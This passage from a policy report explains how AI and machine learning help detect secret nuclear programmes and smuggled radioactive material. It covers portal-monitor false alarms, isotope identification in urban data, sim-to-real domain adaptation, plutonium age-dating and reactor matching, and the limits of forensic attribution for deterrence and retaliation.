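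The new team uses information from its members' governments and from open sources. Before publication, it warned 35 countries that MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) would mention them and gave them a chance to reply. But it has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it, so both can dismiss its findings as partisan more easily than those of a UN body. When 11 countries and the EU endorsed its work in October 2026, North Korea called their statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

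Researchers outside government can still follow some of this trade. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) covers a report by a South Korean human rights group and the British research group Data Desk. The two groups allege that banned exports of coal and minerals have recovered, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia. If they are right, the trade is growing even though outsiders can see it, so a better algorithm would not stop it.

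### Whether AI favours the searcher

The published studies measure only AI's usefulness to searchers, which is greatest when they already have examples of what they are looking for. AI can use 101 missile sites, one type of dome or 55 companies as the starting point for a much larger search, and do in hours what used to take weeks. It has been less useful for finding the first example of something new. If a state built a small enrichment plant with domestic parts, there would be little evidence for either image models or trade models to detect.

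No comparable study measures how much AI helps a state hide a programme, so claims that AI favours the hider rest on argument. Allison and Herzog's best argument is that bureaucracy, commercial secrecy and concerns about sovereignty may keep useful detection tools out of use for years. SCSP's findings about American image analysts support this.

Searchers have one lasting advantage, because a secret programme must avoid exposure through every kind of evidence until it finishes. If satellite images, trade records, publications and informants each had an independent 10% chance of exposing a programme in any year, the chance that at least one of them would expose it that year would be about 34%.

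| Assumptions (all invented) | Chance of discovery before the programme finishes |
|---|---|
| Four kinds of evidence at 10% a year, over five years | 88% |
| AI raises each to 15% | 96% |
| AI instead shortens the programme to three years | 72% |
| AI does both | 86% |
| AI raises each to 15% over five years, but two of the four are lost | 80% |

In the fourth row, AI's benefits to the two sides almost cancel out. All of these figures are probably too high because they treat the chances as independent, when a government that is careful about one thing is likely to be careful about everything. The last row suggests that access to evidence can matter more than software quality, since a searcher with better AI but only half the sources does worse than one with all four sources and no AI. Governments looking for secret programmes therefore have good reason to keep trade records open and protect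 their informants, as well as to buy better models.

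## Detecting smuggled material and tracing its origin

Nuclear material that leaves a plant unnoticed may still be found at a border post or on a city street. Detection establishes that radioactive material is present, and nuclear forensics works out where it came from. Both use radiation detectors, but mistakes are far more serious in forensics, because a laboratory that names the wrong country could help start a war, while a false alarm at a border delays a harmless lorry by a few minutes.

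### How a detector recognises an isotope

Many radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays, a form of radiation similar to X-rays, and each isotope emits them at its own set of energies. Caesium-137, for example, emits them at 662 kiloelectronvolts (a unit of energy), and the potassium-40 in ordinary soil at 1,460. A common detector uses a sodium iodide crystal, which flashes when a gamma ray hits it. The more energy the ray deposits in the crystal, the brighter the flash. Software counts the flashes at each energy and plots them as a spectrum, in which each isotope produces its own pattern of peaks.

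The spectrum is easy to read if the detector can stay beside a strong source for several minutes. A detector in a moving car may have only a few seconds, and the background changes along the route. Ghawaly, Nicholson and colleagues (2020), in *Data for training and testing radiation detection algorithms in an urban environment*, point out that a granite building may stand next to a concrete one, with different amounts of natural potassium, uranium and thorium. A jump in the total radiation count may therefore mean only that the car has passed a different building. The spectrum gives software a better chance of telling a new building from a new source.

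### Innocent alarms

The United States uses about 1,300 radiation portal monitors to screen vehicles, cargo and mail, according to Marine Link. *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings*, by Geelhood, Ely and colleagues, describes a two-stage system in which every vehicle passes a first scan and officers send the questionable ones to a second. The first scan can be set off by naturally radioactive cargo, such as tiles, or by a driver who has recently had a medical scan or treatment with a radioactive drug.

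Fundación Valenciaport reports that about 2,400 trucks a day passed one checkpoint at the port of Valencia in Spain, and that roughly 10% of them set off innocent alarms in 2013. If that rate held all year, the checkpoint would have produced about 88,000 innocent alarms, 19 times the number of incidents recorded worldwide in the IAEA's trafficking database since 1993.

Software that identifies the isotope can save much of this work. If the spectrum shows natural thorium and the cargo papers list ceramic tiles, an officer can usually clear the truck quickly. Valencia tested a neural network that reduced the number of innocent alarms staff had to process. But GAO found that replacement portals for American ports raised more nuisance alarms in tests than planned. Ghawaly and colleagues warn that operators who see too many false alarms may stop taking them seriously, and that raising the alarm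 threshold would mean missing more real sources.

For *An analysis of gamma-ray data collected at traffic intersections in Northern Virginia*, Hoteling, Moore and colleagues (2021) mounted 19 detectors on traffic lights and ran them for 443 days. Two analysts labelled the first month's unusual readings by hand, and the team used 3,555 of these to train models that labelled the rest. Removing instrument faults left 48,974 unusual readings, or nearly seven per detector per day.

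The models attributed 90% of these readings to four isotopes, three of them medical and the fourth caesium-137, which construction companies use in measuring instruments. The timing supports these attributions. Readings of industrial isotopes peaked twice a day, consistent with workers driving to and from a site, while those of most medical isotopes peaked just after noon. Ignoring the four isotopes would cut alarms across all 19 detectors from about 133 a day to 13. But the source in the Goiânia accident was also caesium-137, so the police could not safely ignore that isotope.

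When the team drove known sources past the detectors, the models also mislabelled cobalt-60 on every pass, usually as rain. Rain can cause unusual readings because it washes natural radioactive particles out of the air. Cobalt-60 had not appeared in the first month's data, so it was not one of the labels the models could assign.

### From a simulated street to real ones

Researchers cannot place weapons-grade plutonium around a city to train a detection model, so they use simulated data. The NNSA ran a competition based on such data. *How to Host a Data Competition* (2019) describes the first round, held in early 2018 for 16 teams from American government laboratories. A public round followed from March to May 2019.

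Ghawaly and colleagues created the data for the public round using a simulated street based on Knoxville, Tennessee. The sources included highly enriched uranium, weapons-grade plutonium and isotopes from medicine and industry. Competitors received 9,700 labelled drives, according to *Detecting, identifying, and localizing radiological material in urban environments using scan statistics* (2020). For each new drive, they had to say whether there was a source, what it was, and when the detector had passed closest to it. The street was unrealistically empty, with no parked cars, pedestrians or other traffic, and the search vehicle kept a constant speed during each drive.

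A newer dataset, RADAI, adds rain, cosmic rays and more varied streets, and each of its 600 drives lasts about an hour. *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments* (Bachleda, Minar and colleagues, 2026) uses RADAI to compare neural networks with an older method, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The best network stacks successive spectra and detects patterns in them, much as an image model does with the colours of a photograph.

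| False alarms allowed | Sources found by the best neural network | Sources found by NMF |
|---|---|---|
| Under one an hour | 43% | 42% |
| Under one every four hours | 21% | 33% |
| Under one every eight hours | 16% | 30% |

The neural network did slightly better than NMF when one false alarm an hour was allowed, but found only about half as many sources as NMF under the strictest false-alarm limit. At one false alarm an hour, it correctly identified 31% of nuclear materials, compared with 21% for NMF. These percentages don't measure how often a real search would succeed, because RADAI deliberately uses sources weak enough to challenge existing software.

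NMF also learns from data, but its model is much simpler. It represents the background as a mixture of a few typical spectra, then tests whether adding a known source explains a new reading better:

$$\text{alarm score} = 2\ln\frac{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{background and source})}{P(\text{reading} \mid \text{background alone})}$$

*Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jones, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which caesium-137 scores 36.8 against an alarm threshold of 21.6. A score of 21.6 means the reading is about 49,000 times more probable if the source is present than if it is absent. The threshold has to be this high because the software tests a new reading every second, or 28,800 times in an eight-hour shift, and compares each one with many possible sources.

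Jones and colleagues also trained ordinary NMF in Washington, D.C. and tested it on readings from rural New Mexico, where the different background caused numerous false alarms. Rain had a similar effect. Their adaptive version relearns the background from recent readings every ten minutes. It also raised many false alarms in New Mexico at first, but fewer after the first update. In field tests with four sources at six distances, it detected sources other than natural materials from further away than two older methods did, at the same rate of one false alarm an hour.

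AZoCleantech's *Rapid Identification of Radioactive Sources Using Advanced Aerial Computational Modeling Tools* (October 2026) reported that Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute had developed a computational method that identifies radioactive material from an aircraft within seconds and estimates its amount and position more precisely.

### Why simulated spectra are not enough

Researchers can simulate as many labelled spectra as they want, but a real detector may blur the peaks differently, drift with temperature or pick up background radiation that the simulation left out. Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, measured the effect of such differences by training models on simulated spectra of 32 isotopes and testing them on real readings from hand-held detectors. One model identified only 75% of the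 real spectra correctly.

The researchers then also trained the model on real spectra without isotope labels. Training penalised the model for representing real and simulated spectra differently, while still requiring it to identify the simulated ones correctly. Accuracy rose to 90%. A model trained on labelled real spectra scored 100%, but that test was easy because each spectrum contained one isotope with a strong signal, and the training and test spectra came from the same set of measurements.

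A highly accurate model can also reach its answers for poor reasons. Lalor, Adams and Hagen (2024), in *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification*, examined which parts of a plutonium spectrum influenced two models. The model trained on both simulated and real data relied on plutonium's characteristic peaks. The one trained only on real data relied heavily on a low-energy band that might be less reliable with another detector.

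### What a sample reveals about its past

Once the police have seized material, a laboratory can examine it much more thoroughly than a portal can. Four kinds of evidence are especially useful:

- Isotopes: the share of uranium-235 shows how far somebody enriched the uranium. The mixture of plutonium isotopes depends on the type of reactor and how long the fuel stayed in it.
- Impurities: traces of other elements can come from the original ore or from the chemicals and equipment at a plant.
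- Age: some isotopes decay into others at a known rate, which works like a clock.
- Surface texture: the shape of tiny particles depends partly on how a plant made the material and how somebody stored it.

For plutonium, one such clock is the decay of plutonium-241 into americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. If purification removed all the americium, and *R* is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom, the years since then are approximately

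$$t = 14.3 \times \log_2(1+R)$$

A plutonium sample with one americium-241 atom for every ten of plutonium-241 was last purified about two years ago, and one with equal numbers was last purified about 14 years ago. A plant that closed ten years ago could not have purified the first sample.

Forensic evidence often narrows down where smuggled material came from without identifying the exact source. Bulgarian customs officers seized a small amount of highly enriched uranium in 1999. American scientists determined its enrichment and roughly when it had last been purified, but they could not identify the plant it came from.

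### Uranium under the microscope

Machine learning is well suited to analysing surface texture because experts find texture hard to describe in numbers. In *Model editing for distribution shifts in uranium oxide morphological analysis* (2024), Brown, Nizinski and colleagues trained an image model on electron-microscope pictures of uranium compounds. Laboratories had made the compounds by five production routes and converted them into three oxides. The model identified how the material was made with 97.9% accuracy on pictures it had not trained on.

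Those pictures came from the same microscope as the training set. The model did much worse on samples that had aged under changing heat and humidity, and on pictures of the original materials taken with a different microscope. Both are normal for seized material, which may have been stored in a shed for years and then examined with whatever microscope the nearest laboratory has.

Brown and colleagues tried to repair the model with small edits. Retraining the whole network on aged samples reduced its accuracy on fresh ones too much. Changing a single layer worked better, especially when they also restricted the form of the change. These edits substantially improved accuracy on aged samples but helped only modestly with the second microscope.

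The oldest samples, aged for 60 days, were an exception. Edits based on samples of other ages hardly helped with them, and edits based on them did not carry over well to other ages. A different scientist had taken the pictures of these samples, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted to the pictures' brightness and contrast instead of to the uranium. In a real investigation, a model could similarly match a sample to a country because of how the microscope operator took the pictures.

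### Matching plutonium to a reactor

Researchers at Texas A&M University match separated plutonium to a type of reactor by comparing ten isotope ratios with a large database. Simulations supply the ratios to expect for each reactor type, amount of fuel use and time since the fuel left the reactor. The method picks the combination that makes the measured ratios most likely. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the likelihood is

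$$\text{likelihood} \propto \exp\left[-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(\frac{\text{measured}_i-\text{predicted}_i}{\text{error}_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Osborn, Glennon and colleagues tested this approach on real plutonium in *Experimental validation of a nuclear forensics methodology for source reactor-type discrimination*. But O'Neal, Chirayath and Cheng (2022) report in *A Machine Learning Method for the Forensics Attribution of Separated Plutonium* that it failed on samples that mixed plutonium with different histories, so they developed a machine-learning method for such samples. *Characterization of plutonium for nuclear forensics using machine learning techniques* applied four standard classifiers to the same ratios.

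The shortage of real samples is a bigger problem than the choice of algorithm. *Validation of a Machine-learning-based Nuclear Forensics Methodology* (O'Neal, Martinson and Chirayath, 2023) tested the newer approach on one new plutonium sample. This is a useful check on the simulations, but one sample cannot establish an error rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a method is wrong less than 5% of the time would take 59 correct answers out of 59, on samples as varied as those found in practice.

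### Sources missing from the library

Forensic scientists compare a sample with a reference library, but they have few reference samples from the countries that worry them most. Governments keep the exact composition of their weapons material secret, and North Korea has not admitted IAEA inspectors since 2009. Simulation can fill some gaps for plutonium if analysts know enough about the reactor. It helps less with impurities and surface texture, which depend on the details of a particular plant.

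A gap in the library can produce a confident wrong answer, as with cobalt-60 in Virginia. Suppose the true source of some plutonium is missing, and the library contains only reactors A and B. The predictions for A miss all ten measured ratios by two standard errors, and those for B miss them by three. The likelihood formula makes A about 70 billion times more likely than B, so software that had to choose between them would report near certainty. But if A were the true source, a fit this bad would occur only about once in 60,000 samples. Forensic software should therefore report how well the best match fits the measurements, as well as how much more likely it is than the others, and should be able to return "none of these".

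### From a laboratory match to an accusation

Technical attribution means identifying the process, plant or country that made the material. Political attribution means deciding who is responsible for the material ending up where it was found. Laboratory work alone cannot show this, because the material might have been stolen, sold by a corrupt official or passed on by another government.

The uranium that Libya received from A.Q. Khan's network shows the difference between identifying who produced material and identifying who sold it. In early 2005 American officials concluded that the uranium had probably come from North Korea. They had no North Korean sample to compare it with, so they relied partly on ruling out other countries. Press reports a few weeks later said that North Korea had supplied the uranium to Pakistan, and that the seller to Libya was Pakistani. If so, the laboratories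 had identified the producer correctly, but a government that relied on their finding alone would have wrongly blamed North Korea for the sale to Libya.

### Would reliable tracing deter suppliers?

A government might hesitate to give terrorists nuclear material if it expected the victim to trace the material and retaliate. O'Neal and Chirayath (2021), in *Attribution Of Separated Plutonium Using Machine Learning Techniques*, say that the ability to trace plutonium would also deter smugglers. Risenmay, in *Application of Supervised Machine Learning to Search for Nuclear Fallout Analytes*, argues that the ability to identify the type of device after an explosion would have a similar deterrent effect if others knew it was reliable. President George W. Bush made the threat of retaliation explicit after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, when he said that he would hold the country "fully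 accountable" for any transfer of nuclear weapons or material.

The threat to punish suppliers works only if leaders believe it. In April 2008 American officials said North Korea had helped Syria build the reactor Israel had bombed the year before. That October the United States removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, as part of a disarmament deal. Identifying a supplier therefore need not lead to punishment. This doesn't prove that the threat was empty, because helping another state build a reactor is much less serious than arming terrorists.

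Theft is a harder problem for the argument, because a government cannot be deterred from a transfer it never chose to make. Threatening to punish negligent states might persuade them to guard their material better, but it would also give them a reason to hide a theft when other countries most needed to know about it. Promising leniency to governments that report thefts quickly would reduce this problem, though a government that had deliberately transferred material could then falsely report a theft.

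Better forensics might also add little to existing deterrence. Few states have weapons-usable material, and fewer have links with groups that might use it, so intelligence agencies would already have a short list of suspects. Forensics would be most useful for ruling out some of those suspects, which could matter a great deal in the days after an attack, when *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) expects "extraordinary pressure" for a fast and accurate assessment. Risenmay notes that laboratory work can take days or weeks, and studies whether machine learning can get useful answers sooner from gamma-ray readings taken at the site.

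### The standard of proof

How strong the evidence must be depends on what a government intends to do with it. An uncertain match is good enough to decide which smuggling route to investigate. A criminal court would expect stronger evidence. American federal judges consider whether scientists have tested a method, whether it has a known error rate and whether other experts accept it. The error rate of a plutonium classifier would be hard to establish with only a few real test samples. No agreed standard exists for military retaliation, where a mistake could kill thousands of innocent people.

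Even an accurate method leaves doubt if there are many suspects. Suppose that ten countries are equally likely to have made a sample. A method recognises material from country A 95% of the time, and wrongly attributes other countries' material to A 5% of the time. If it names A, the chance that A made the material is only 68%. If separate intelligence had already raised the chance to 50%, the match would raise it to 95%. That figure holds only if the match and the intelligence are independent, and they may not be, because analysts who know which country their government suspects may choose the settings or reference samples that confirm it.

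An AI method for matching smuggled material to its source should pass blind tests on real samples, including some from sources missing from its reference library, before anyone relies on it in a crisis. A second laboratory should repeat the measurements without knowing the suspected source, and scientists should be able to identify the isotopes or impurities that produced the match. Other governments would probably want to check the evidence themselves, especially after the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. That would require sharing the reference data, which the accusing government might want to keep secret, for example because it was obtained through spies.
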